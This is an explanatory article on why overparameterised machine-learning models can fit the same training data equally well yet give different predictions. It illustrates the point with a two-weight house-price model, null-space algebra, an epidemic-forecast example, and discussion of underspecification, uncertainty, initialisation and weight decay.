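# Underdetermined predictions in overparameterised models: when training data fit many answers equally well

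## What it means for a prediction to be underdetermined

A prediction from a machine-learning model is underdetermined when another model of the same design could fit the same training data equally well but give a different answer for the same input. This is a property of individual predictions, so the training data may determine most of a model's answers while a few depend on accidents of training. A person reading the output sees a single answer in either case. Very large networks are especially prone to the problem, but it can occur even in a model with two adjustable parameters.

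### The basic terms

A model here is a formula that turns an input into a prediction. Its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in the formula, and its architecture is the number of parameters and the way they combine with the input. A loss function scores how far the predictions fall from the correct answers, called labels. Training searches for parameter values that make the loss on a set of labelled examples as small as possible. In *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics*, Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021) trained a network with about a thousand parameters to recognise phases of quantum matter, while large language models have billions of parameters.

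The optimiser does the searching. For neural networks, it is usually some version of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The search starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order. A single number, the seed, sets these random choices. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, studied three sources of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the data, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source and holding the others fixed. Networks with nearly the same accuracy still disagreed about individual inputs, and new starting weights often caused more of that disagreement than a new data order or new dropout did.

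Modellers test a trained model on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled examples kept back from training. These examples are normally drawn at random from the same source as the training examples, so a good score shows that the model predicts well on new examples from that source.

An overparameterised model has more parameters than its training data can determine. When the number of parameters m exceeds the number of examples n, infinitely many parameter settings can fit every example exactly. Azizan and Hassibi (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, note that these settings typically form a surface of m − n dimensions. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, each with one number to predict, two perfect fits can differ along 950,000 dimensions.

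### Two weights and two data points

For example, the model y = w1·x1 + w2·x2 could predict the price of a house, y, in units of $100,000, from its number of bedrooms, x1, and bathrooms, x2. We train it on two houses, one with input (1,1) and label 2, and the other with input (2,2) and label 4. Each house has the same number of bedrooms as bathrooms.

The first house requires w1 + w2 = 2. The second requires 2·w1 + 2·w2 = 4, which is the same equation doubled. If the loss is the sum of squared errors, it equals 5·(w1 + w2 − 2)², which is zero for every pair of weights that adds up to 2. The two examples therefore supply only one independent constraint on the two parameters. Comparing the number of parameters with the number of examples can thus understate how much freedom a model has.

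Here are five of the perfect fits, with their predictions for two new houses.

| w1 | w2 | Training loss | Prediction at (10,10) | Prediction at (2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| 7 | −5 | 0 | 20 | 9 |
| −4 | 6 | 0 | 20 | −2 |

At (10,10) the prediction is 10·(w1 + w2), which must be 20 because the weights add up to 2. At (2,1) it is 2·w1 + w2, which equals 2 + w1. The data place no limit on w1, so the prediction at (2,1) can be any number, including a negative price.

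The same algebra covers every other house. For a bedrooms and b bathrooms, a perfect fit predicts 2b + (a − b)·w1. The free weight drops out when a equals b and matters more the further apart the counts are: raising w1 by one moves the prediction by 1 at (2,1) and by 9 at (10,1). A mansion far larger than anything on record gets one price from the whole family of models, while an ordinary two-bedroom house gets every price there is. (Whether 20 is the right price for the mansion is a separate matter. All the models could be wrong about it together.)

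### The definition

*Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2020) defines a prediction at an input as underdetermined if many different predictions there are equally consistent with the training data and the learning specification, meaning the architecture and the loss function. The paper uses this definition for a method that estimates, from a single trained model, how much predictions vary among neighbouring models with nearly the same training loss.

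The definition requires different predictions, not just different parameters. For example, the weights (7, −5) and (1, 1) give the same prediction at (10, 10). In the house example, "equally consistent" means zero loss, but real networks seldom reach exactly the same loss twice, so someone has to decide how small a difference still counts as equal.

The 2020 title has "extrapolation" where one might expect "underdetermination", and Madras and colleagues distinguished three things that people mean by that word:

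- predicting on an input outside the support of the training data, that is, outside the region the training inputs come from;
- predicting with high statistical uncertainty;
- making a prediction that depends strongly on arbitrary choices outside the learning specification, such as the seed.

An underdetermined prediction is extrapolation in the sense of dependence on arbitrary choices. Nothing in the definition mentions distance from the training data.

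Philosophers of science have long studied a problem they call underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces it with a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. The entry traces the scientific version to Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine, who asked how far evidence can settle which theory to believe. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, brought a related problem to statisticians' attention. He named it the Rashomon Effect, after the film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. He observed that many different equations often have about the same minimum error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from fresh random weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal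 test error. He was mainly concerned that each solution gave a different picture of which variables matter, rather than that the solutions might disagree about a particular case.

### What the claim holds fixed

A prediction is underdetermined only relative to a specification. Changing the specification can make a prediction underdetermined or determined, even if the data stay the same.

The model's architecture affects which predictions the data determine. If the modeller gives bedrooms and bathrooms equal weight, one parameter remains, the data fix it at 1, and the predicted price at (2,1) is 3. If the modeller instead adds a term, w3·(x1 − 1)·(x1 − 2), to the original formula, w3 can take any value without affecting the fit, because the term is zero for both houses in the data. At (10,10) the term equals 72·w3, so the prediction, previously fixed at 20, becomes 20 + 72·w3 and is no longer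 determined by the data.

The optimiser and the starting weights can also determine predictions that the data leave open. After each example, stochastic gradient descent corrects each weight in the original two-weight model by a small step size times the error times that weight's input. Starting from (1, 3), the model predicts 4 for the first house, which is 2 too high. With a step size of 0.1, both weights fall by 0.2, to (0.8, 2.8). Because the two inputs are equal, every step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at 2. Training ends at (0, 2), and the model prices the (2,1) house at 2. Training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), which gives a price of 3.

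Azizan and Hassibi proved the general result for linear models with squared loss. If an exact fit exists and the steps are small enough, stochastic gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest to the starting weights. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes the same effect by splitting the starting weights into two components, one that training corrects and one that the data do not constrain, which gradient descent does not change.

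A different optimiser can reach different weights from the same starting point. Exponentiated gradient descent, another member of the family that Azizan and Hassibi analyse, multiplies the weights, whereas ordinary gradient descent adds to them. From (1, 3), it shrinks both weights by the same factor and ends at (0.5, 1.5), so the predicted price at (2, 1) is now 2.5.

If the specification includes the optimiser, the starting weights and the seed, only one answer remains and the prediction is no longer underdetermined. This definition is legitimate, but it makes the concept nearly useless, because a predicted house price would still depend on a choice that had nothing to do with houses.

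On real hardware, even a fixed seed may not determine a single answer. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) concerns a reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and reward, for dividing money among investments. Runs with the same configuration, seed and device scored from −5.1% to +33.5% on the validation objective, and their excess returns on test data ranged from −83.1% to +306.7%. The runs started with weights that were identical to the last bit, but differed in the order in which the graphics processor carried out the arithmetic, which alters the rounding.

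Those figures don't cleanly measure underdetermination, because the runs were not equally good and because, in this kind of training, a changed action changes the data for the next update. But tiny differences can also matter in more ordinary training. In an experiment in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), changing one starting weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, with everything else fixed, produced a substantially different network. Engineers can force the arithmetic into a fixed order, though this slows training. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), careful settings of this kind make training repeatable on a given platform and software release, but generally not across types of graphics processor or software versions. A specification may therefore have to include the type of processor to leave only one answer.

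*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) sorts developers' choices into three kinds, which helps in deciding which ones belong in the specification. Developers make intentional choices because they understand the effect, conventional choices because everyone else does the same, and arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, for no reason that bears on the result. Most real choices are a mixture. There is a good case for including the intentional ones in the specification. For example, if the modeller knows that bedrooms and bathrooms add equal value, giving them equal weights reflects information about houses and should narrow the range of answers.

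Conventional choices are harder to classify. Ganesh and colleagues point out that shared habits make models from different developers behave alike. If ten firms all started gradient descent from zero, their models would all price the (2,1) house at $300,000, but they would agree because of the shared starting point, not because of the sales records. Ganesh and colleagues also criticise much of the research for holding the dataset and the class of models fixed, which hides the effect of earlier decisions about collecting and cleaning data.

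Two analysts who hold different things fixed can therefore disagree about whether a prediction is underdetermined without either being mistaken. A complete claim includes what is held fixed. For example, the price at (2,1) is underdetermined among linear models without an intercept that have zero squared loss on these two houses.

### One prediction or a whole pipeline

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) study a related property of the whole training procedure. They call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, as in the example of the two houses. They retrain practical systems with small changes, such as a new seed, and look for differences that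 the ordinary held-out test misses.

An underspecified pipeline can still make predictions that are fully determined. Suppose the held-out set for the house model contains a (3,3) house that sold for 6 and a (5,5) house that sold for 10. Every pair of weights on the line w1 + w2 = 2 gets a perfect score, so the pipeline is underspecified. Yet every such pair predicts a price of 20 for a (10,10) house. Knowing that a pipeline is underspecified is a reason to worry about its predictions in general, but it doesn't show which ones are underdetermined.

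The two concepts also differ in the data used to compare models. Underspecification uses held-out data, while underdetermination, as Madras and colleagues define it, uses the training data. Suppose the (5,5) house in the held-out set is replaced with a (3,1) house that sold for 5. Of the weights that fit the training data, only (1.5, 0.5) now pass the held-out test, so a modeller who discards every fit that fails it has a pipeline with one answer. The two training houses alone still leave the price at (2,1) open. The extra sale settles it at 3.5, because the modeller has used that sale to choose the weights and not only to check them.

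Researchers do not keep "underdetermined" and "underspecified" separate, partly because of the paper that supplied the definition. By December 2021 Madras, Atwood and D'Amour had retitled it *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles*. They dropped the three senses of extrapolation and instead called a model "underspecified at a test input", which they say is equivalent to calling the prediction there underdetermined. D'Amour, who worked on both papers, has therefore used "underspecified" for single inputs and for entire pipelines.

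Later work broadens the term "underspecification" further. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), on medical imaging, treats it largely as variation in scores from one seed to the next. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies it to networks that do equally well on the training objective through different internal mechanisms. Such networks could in principle agree on every prediction. It is simplest to call a prediction at a given input underdetermined and a training pipeline underspecified.

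## How this differs from unfamiliar inputs and from high uncertainty

An unfamiliar input and a noisy label are both good reasons to doubt a prediction, but neither shows whether the data determine it. We can separate the three conditions by adding conflicting sales to the house example. Suppose two one-bedroom, one-bathroom houses sold, one for 1 and the other for 3, while the (2,2) house still sold for 4. No linear model can match both of the smaller sales. If s = w1 + w2, the squared loss is (s − 1)² + (s − 3)² + (2s − 4)², which has its minimum, 2, at s = 2. The best-fitting weights are therefore the same as before. They all price a (1,1) house at 2, so the data determine the prediction, even though it will probably be about $100,000 too high or too low.

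| House | Distance to nearest training house | Conflicting labels there? | Price from the best-fitting models | Underdetermined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10,10) | 11.3 | No | 20 | No |
| (2,1) | 1 | No | Any number | Yes |
| (1,1), sold at 1 and at 3 | 0 | Yes | 2 | No |

A rule that accepts only predictions close to the training data would accept the price at (2,1) and reject the one at (10,10). The house at (2,1) is also not unusual. The records include a house with two bedrooms and a house with one bathroom, but no house with both.

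Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, study the related problem of predicting the effect of a drug combination when each drug has been tested only alone. Suppose the effect is w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x1·x2, where x1 and x2 are the doses. Single-drug trials determine w1 and w2, but the last term is zero in all of them, so they do not determine w3 or the effect of the combination. Dropping the last term would give a single prediction by assuming that the drugs do not interact. Šola and colleagues prove that the data can determine the effect even with interactions, under other strong assumptions. Random variation must enter before a nonlinear response function is applied, not after, and the response must consistently rise or consistently fall as that variation increases. The spread of outcomes in single-drug trials then gives information about the response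 beyond the tested doses. The neural networks they use in practice do not explicitly enforce all of the theorem's assumptions.

### Support, convex hull and distance

If an agency sells only houses with equal numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, (2,1) lies outside the support of the training data, the region its inputs can come from. So does (10,10), unless the agency sells ten-bedroom houses. The training data determine the price of (10,10) but not of (2,1), so lying outside the support does not by itself make a prediction underdetermined.

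A prediction can also be undetermined when the input lies inside the span of the training inputs. If the model includes the extra term w3·(x1 − 1)·(x1 − 2), the predicted price of a (3,3) house becomes 6 + 2·w3, and the two sales don't determine w3. The agency could easily sell such a house next week.

*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) measures how much freedom a class of functions has outside the support. The measure is the largest gap, within a distance δ of the support, between any two functions in the class that agree everywhere on it. For functions whose slope never exceeds L, the gap is 2Lδ. For functions that only have to be monotone, meaning that they never change direction, it is infinite. For linear functions it is zero, provided that the training inputs spread out in every direction. The house records lie along one line, so linear functions that fit them can still give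 different prices at (2,1). Because the functions already agree on the whole support, even unlimited data from the same source would not close any remaining gap.

A common alternative to the support is the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the training inputs. In two dimensions, it is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the points. For the two original houses, it is the line segment from (1,1) to (2,2). Many researchers use "interpolation" for predictions at inputs inside the hull and "extrapolation" for those outside it.

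Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that with more than about 100 dimensions, practically every new input lies outside the convex hull of the training data. They cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of N earlier points if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and almost surely inside if N is above that threshold. At d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

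*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that the volume of a high-dimensional object concentrates near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 5% of the radius holds 99.4% of the volume. A new point therefore tends to lie beyond the existing points in some direction, even when it comes from the same source.

Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to represent each image as 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of a million training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and to 1% with 30. A test that puts nearly every input in the same category can't identify which predictions to distrust, and networks predict many of these inputs well. The problem also starts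 well below 100 dimensions. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) found a considerable portion of samples outside the hull in data with 23 dimensions and more than a million examples.

The same difficulty arises with text. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model's training support as the sequences in its pretraining data, and notes that users almost never type one of those sequences exactly.

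Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the claim that networks always extrapolate. He studied image classifiers whose last hidden layer had 128 units, and found that compressing that layer's activity to eight numbers, and sometimes four, preserved their accuracy. In this smaller space, most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training data. With 16 numbers, about half did, and distance to the nearest training example predicted correct classification much better than hull membership did. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both accounts are probably right, because an input can lie outside the hull of the raw data and still be close to the lower-dimensional surface on which the data lie.

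Distance is therefore somewhat useful for predicting accuracy on ordinary test images, but it is a poor guide to whether a prediction is underdetermined, because that depends on direction. Changing a house from (2,2) to (10,10) along the diagonal leaves its price determined, while removing one bathroom from (2,2) is enough to make the price underdetermined.

Agreement between networks can also be misleading where there is a gap in the middle of the training data. Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks on a noisy sine curve, using inputs from −1 to 0 and from 1 to 2. The networks disagreed most on inputs below −1 and above 2. They agreed more closely between 0 and 1, although there was no training data there either, and Madras and colleagues advise distrusting those predictions too.

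### Kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) separates three reasons why a prediction may be wrong:

- Noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the variation in outcomes that would remain even with the best possible predictor. Two identical houses can sell for different prices.
- Model uncertainty comes from the choice of model class. The best linear formula may still be a poor description of house prices.
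- Approximation uncertainty comes from limited data. The trained model may differ from the best one in its class.

Model uncertainty and approximation uncertainty together make up epistemic uncertainty, which better knowledge could reduce. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the border between epistemic uncertainty and noise depends on what the modeller records. Suppose the (1,1) house that sold for 1 was in poor condition and the one that sold for 3 was in good condition. The difference in price looks like noise if the modeller doesn't record condition. But if the modeller scores condition as −1, 0 or 1, gives the (2,2) house a 0, and adds the score to the formula with its own weight, then w1 + w2 = 2 and a condition weight of 1 fit all three sales exactly.

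Large networks can also be uncertain about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that classifiers were unusually uncertain about ImageNet photographs containing several labelled objects, although these photographs come from the same source as the training images. The paper also tested 14 networks on images from other sources. With the uncertainty threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the networks also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average. A classifier that separates cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other, because its training did not require it to learn what else an image might show.

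Underdetermination is epistemic, since a suitable extra sale would remove it. It is closest to approximation uncertainty, except that more data of the same kind may not help. Suppose a Bayesian modeller starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights, and updates it as sales come in. Her prior gives each weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The price at (2,1) equals 1.5·(w1 + w2) + 0.5·(w1 − w2). Sales of houses with equal numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms give information only about the sum of the weights. After a million such sales, the sum is almost certain, but the difference still has its original variance of 2. The price at (2,1) therefore keeps a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 2), or about 0.71, which is $71,000. If she had started with a standard deviation of 10 for each weight, it would be $710,000.

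An exact Bayesian calculation thus includes underdetermination, as Madras and colleagues note, but here the size of the remaining uncertainty comes entirely from the prior. (Cheaper methods such as the Laplace approximation, which estimates the spread from the shape of the loss around one trained model, break down in this situation.)

The example also limits an argument by Li and colleagues. They say that epistemic uncertainty cannot measure unfamiliarity, because with unlimited familiar data the modeller becomes certain of every parameter. In their experiment, which trained a single linear layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data did make this uncertainty less useful for spotting unfamiliar images. But the general argument assumes that the data eventually determine all the parameters, and in the example even a million sales from the diagonal would not determine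 w1.

Common estimates of uncertainty leave out some of its sources. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) distinguish data uncertainty, which is how much a prediction would change with another sample of training data, from procedural uncertainty, which is how much it would change with another seed. A deep ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different seeds, captures only procedural uncertainty. The researchers checked this on an artificial curve by training networks on 20 fresh datasets with 10 starting points each. An ordinary ensemble of 10 networks underestimated the variation across these networks.

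An ensemble also can't reveal errors that all its members share. On the part of the curve that oscillated quickly and had almost no noise, the networks made similar wrong predictions. The estimated epistemic uncertainty there was low, and the estimated noise was too high because it included the error. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds.

Procedural uncertainty is the concept closest to underdetermination, but the two differ. Gradient descent that always starts from (0,0) predicts a price of 3 for the (2,1) house in every run. Procedural uncertainty is then zero, even though other prices for that house still fit the training data equally well.

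### A correct model with an open forecast

Underdetermination can ruin a forecast even when the model is exactly right and the data contain no noise. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrate this with the SIR model of epidemics, which divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β·(I/N)·S − I/D,

where β is the rate of transmission and D is the average time that a person stays infectious. The first term counts new infections and the second counts recoveries.

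Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is still susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)·I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate this rate from early case counts, but not β or D separately.

Suppose 10 people in a population of one million are infected, and infections grow at a rate of 0.1 per day. When nearly everyone starts out susceptible, the standard formula for the peak is N·(1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD)). The three pairs of β and D below give the same early growth.

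| β (per day) | D (days) | β − 1/D | Infected on day 20 | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | about 74 | about 4,300 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | about 74 | about 153,000 |
| 0.11 | 100 | 0.1 | about 74 | about 691,000 |

On day 20 the three curves differ by less than one person, but their peaks differ by a factor of about 160. This is because the product βD, the number of people one case infects at the start, limits the epidemic, and early growth does not determine that product.

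D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the SIR model itself, so no error in the equations could explain a bad forecast. They fitted β and D to the early infections by gradient descent and varied only the starting value of D. The fits matched the observed period equally well but forecast peaks orders of magnitude apart. Changing the distribution of starting values also changed the distribution of forecasts, much as the choice of prior determined the Bayesian's uncertainty about the (2,1) house.

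More frequent counts from the same early weeks would barely help. Counts from later weeks would help, because the curve bends as susceptible people run out. By then, though, the forecast is less useful. Outside information can settle the question sooner. If studies of patients show that people stay infectious for 10 days, then β must be 0.2. Epidemiologists constrain their models this way, with data on how the virus behaves in patients and on how often people meet.

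### Misleading cues and sound models that training does not single out

A model can fail in use because the best fit to its training data relies on a misleading cue. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier, reported by Winkler and colleagues in 2019, that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had used the ink to circle lesions they judged cancerous, sometimes perhaps using information not in the photograph. A classifier that ignored the ink would therefore have scored worse on held-out photographs. But doctors won't yet have marked the lesions when they use the classifier to help make a diagnosis.

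The conflicting house sales can reproduce this failure. Suppose the scores of −1 and 1 record an agent's note, made after the sale, that the price was low or high, instead of the condition of the houses. The arithmetic is unchanged, so every exact fit gives the note a weight of 1. New houses have no note, so every trained model loses the same information and makes the same error, whichever seed was used.

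In an underspecified failure, by contrast, a sound model fits the training data as well as the faulty one, but nothing in training favours it. The true values of β and D fit the early epidemic perfectly, but so do many false ones. D'Amour and colleagues argue that this situation is common in perception tasks, where the relevant parts of an image often suffice to identify the object with high certainty. A network that used only those parts would lose no accuracy, but training may produce one that relies on a shortcut.

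Comparing training runs can partly distinguish structural failures from underspecified ones. Identically trained models should share a structural failure, whereas an underspecified failure can vary from run to run. Disagreement between runs is therefore evidence that the data did not determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence of a structural failure, because the runs may all reach the same solution even when others fit the data equally well. Suppose (2,1) houses really sell for 3.5. Every run that starts from (0,0) prices them at 3, so the error looks structural. Yet the weights (1.5, 0.5) fit the original two sales just as well and give the right price.

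## Why overparameterised networks leave predictions open, and what settles them instead

Any two pairs of weights that fit both original house sales differ by a multiple of (1, −1). For example, adding 0.5 to the bedroom weight and subtracting 0.5 from the bathroom weight turns (1, 1) into (1.5, 0.5) without changing the predicted price of either training house. An overparameterised network has many such directions. Training still returns one set of weights, so something other than the data has to determine the position along each direction.

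### The null space of the training data

Write the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels as a vector y. A linear model with weights w fits the data exactly if Xw = y. Now take any vector v with Xv = 0. Then

X(w + v) = Xw + Xv = y,

so the weights w + v fit just as well. The vectors v with this property make up the null space of X. For the two houses, X has the rows (1,1) and (2,2), and its null space consists of the multiples of (1, −1). Noisy labels don't spoil the argument. The squared loss depends on the weights only through Xw, so adding v leaves it unchanged even when no exact fit exists.

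For a new input x, the model predicts x·w, the sum of each feature times its weight. Adding v to w changes this prediction by x·v, so the data determine the prediction if and only if x·v = 0 for every v in the null space of X. This holds exactly when x is a weighted sum of the training inputs, meaning that it lies in the row space of X.

Such inputs have only one possible answer because a linear model that fits the training labels must give a weighted sum of training inputs the same weighted sum of their labels. The (10,10) house is ten times the (1,1) house, so its price must be ten times 2. The (2,1) house is the sum of (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The first part lies in the row space and contributes 3 to the price. The second lies in the null space and contributes 0.5·(w1 − w2), which the sales don't determine.

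With p weights, the null space has p − r dimensions, where r is the rank of X, the number of linearly independent training inputs. The rank can't exceed the number of examples, so a linear model with more weights than examples always has a nonzero null space. Another example shrinks the null space only if its input is not a linear combination of the existing ones. For instance, adding the sale of a (3,1) house raises the rank to 2 and determines every predicted price.

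### From linear models to networks

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, but close to the trained weights θ* a linear approximation is often good:

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ*, x) + J(x)·(θ − θ*).

Here J(x), the Jacobian, lists how fast each output at x changes with each weight. For n training examples with t outputs each, stacking the Jacobians gives a matrix with n·t rows and p columns, which takes the place of X. A small weight change in this matrix's null space leaves every training output the same, to first order. The training data constrain at most n·t directions, so at least p − n·t remain free. A network with a million weights, trained on 50,000 images with ten outputs each, has at least 500,000 free directions.

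Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, make random changes to a trained network within this null space. They prove that these changes preserve every training prediction in the linearised network. The prediction at a new input varies if adding its Jacobian to the stacked training Jacobians raises the rank, which is the row-space test again. Their smallest example fits a quadratic with three parameters to two data points, leaving one degree of freedom.

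The count also applies to the exact, curved set of fits. For networks with smooth activation functions and squared loss, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) gives a theorem that the weights with zero loss form a smooth surface of p − n·t dimensions, though the data may first need an arbitrarily small change. The surface may be empty, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an exact fit exists.

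One weakness of linearising is that it is accurate only near the weights where it is done. For example, if the model is y = a·b·x and the only training example has x = 1 and y = 1, every pair of weights with ab = 1 fits, and these pairs form a curve. At (1, 1) the free direction, along which the linearised output doesn't change, is (1, −1). In the actual model, a step of 0.1 in that direction gives 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, which nearly fits, but a step of 0.5 gives 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

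The other weakness is that linearising around one solution cannot reveal solutions elsewhere. Suppose the formula for house prices is y = w²·x1 + w·x2, where x1 is the number of bedrooms, x2 is the number of bathrooms and w is the only weight. If the only sale is a one-bedroom house without a bathroom, for 1, then w must be 1 or −1. Any small change from either value spoils the fit, so the null-space test shows no freedom. Yet the predicted price of a house with one bedroom and one bathroom is 2 if w is 1 and 0 if w is −1.

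The minima of real networks also fall into separate regions, and Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Yet*, designed a method to move between them. It treats the weights as a particle rolling over the loss surface, with enough speed to leave one valley and enough friction to stop at the bottom of another. On a small network with seven training points, the method produced curves that all passed through the points but spread apart elsewhere. Scores computed from the loss around one trained model, such as Hessian-based ones, can miss this kind of disagreement.

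### How the starting weights fill the gap

For a linear model with squared loss, the gradient is proportional to Xᵀ(Xw − y), a weighted sum of the training inputs. Every step of gradient descent therefore lies in the row space of X and leaves the null-space part of the starting weights unchanged.

Suppose training starts at (0.5, −0.5), which lies entirely in the null space, so the model initially predicts a price of 0 for the (1,1) house. Training raises both weights by the same amount until they add up to 2. The weights end at (1.5, 0.5), which gives a price of 3.5 for the (2,1) house. The earlier start at (0, 0) had no null-space component, so it led to weights of (1, 1) and a price of 3.

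The weights (1, 1) are the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves in the same way that gradient descent from zero reaches this solution in any linear model with an exact fit, because the path never leaves the row space and adding a null-space part to the weights could only increase their norm. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) points out that gradient descent can reach any chosen solution from a suitable starting point. The predicted price at (2, 1) is 3 plus half the starting difference between the two weights, so starting from (50, −50) gives a price of 53.

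Modellers normally draw the starting weights at random. If each has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, their difference has standard deviation σ√2, and the predicted price at (2,1) has standard deviation 0.5·σ√2, or about 0.71σ. With σ = 1, repeated training gives prices with a mean of $300,000 and a standard deviation of $71,000. The Bayesian modeller who used this distribution as her prior had the same uncertainty after a million sales, because neither training nor Bayesian updating changes the initial distribution along the null space. With σ = 0.01, the standard deviation is only $710, so the runs agree closely even though the sales data constrain the price no more than before.

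The fit that training reaches also depends on how the modeller writes the formula. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) shows that gradient descent with very small steps does not always end at the fit closest to the start if the weights are functions of other parameters. For instance, if w1 = u1² and w2 = u2², training u1 and u2 preserves the ratio of the two house weights instead of their difference, so it ends at the same fit as exponentiated gradient descent.

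It is less clear how far this carries over to real networks. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) proves that gradient descent on a linearised network ends at the fit closest to the starting weights, but does not settle whether the same holds for the original network, where the gradient's direction changes during training. The essay *How To Think About Overparameterized Models* argues that large networks still end at roughly the closest fit, because their weights move very little. A commenter objected that gradient descent follows the local slope and has no mechanism for keeping the weights near their starting values.

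The objection is correct in principle. In the model y = a·b·x, gradient descent with tiny steps keeps a² − b² constant, so a start at (2, 0) ends at about (2.06, 0.49), while the fit closest to the start is about (2.11, 0.47). The difference is small here, and it doesn't affect predictions because every pair with ab = 1 gives the same formula, y = x.

### What weight decay changes

Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. For the houses, the total becomes

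5·(w1 + w2 − 2)² + λ·(w1² + w2²),

where λ is a small positive number. The sales do not care how far apart the weights are, but the penalty grows with the difference, so the minimum has w1 = w2 wherever training starts. With λ = 0.1 the two weights add up to about 1.98 and the (2,1) house costs 2.97. As λ shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the minimum-norm fit, a limit that *From Approximation to Emergence* proves for linear models in general.

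The penalty shrinks the weights slowly along the null space, because fitting the data doesn't change them in that direction. Suppose gradient descent uses both sales at every step, with a step size of 0.01 and λ = 0.01. Each step removes about a fifth of the remaining error in the sum of the weights, but only 0.02% of their difference. After 50 steps the fit is nearly complete, but 99% of the starting difference remains. Even after 10,000 steps, about 13.5% remains. A modeller who stops when the training loss stops falling therefore gets a model that still depends on its starting weights, despite the weight decay.

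If the penalty counts as part of the loss, and training runs long enough, the predicted price at (2,1) is no longer underdetermined. But it is settled by the preference for small weights, and which weights count as small depends on the units. If the agency recorded half-bathrooms instead of bathrooms, the training inputs would be (1,2) and (2,4), and the minimum-norm weights would be (0.4, 0.8). The predicted price of the house with two bedrooms and one bathroom would then be 2.4 instead of 3, even though the houses are the same.

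### Averaging over all the fits

A Bayesian averages the predictions of all the fits instead of picking one. Each set of network weights counts in proportion to its posterior probability, which is its probability given the training data. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that this average can be less robust than a single fit when the test inputs differ from the training inputs.

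Their simplest example uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Some pixels near the edges are black, with value zero, in every training image. The weights attached to these pixels always multiply zero, so the data provide no evidence about them and their posterior distribution is the same as the prior. Izmailov and colleagues prove a general version for networks with independent normal priors on the first layer. If the training inputs all lie in a flat subspace, the corresponding combination of first-layer weights keeps its prior distribution exactly. The single most probable set of weights has a zero there. (With a normal prior centred on zero, finding those weights amounts to ordinary training with weight decay.)

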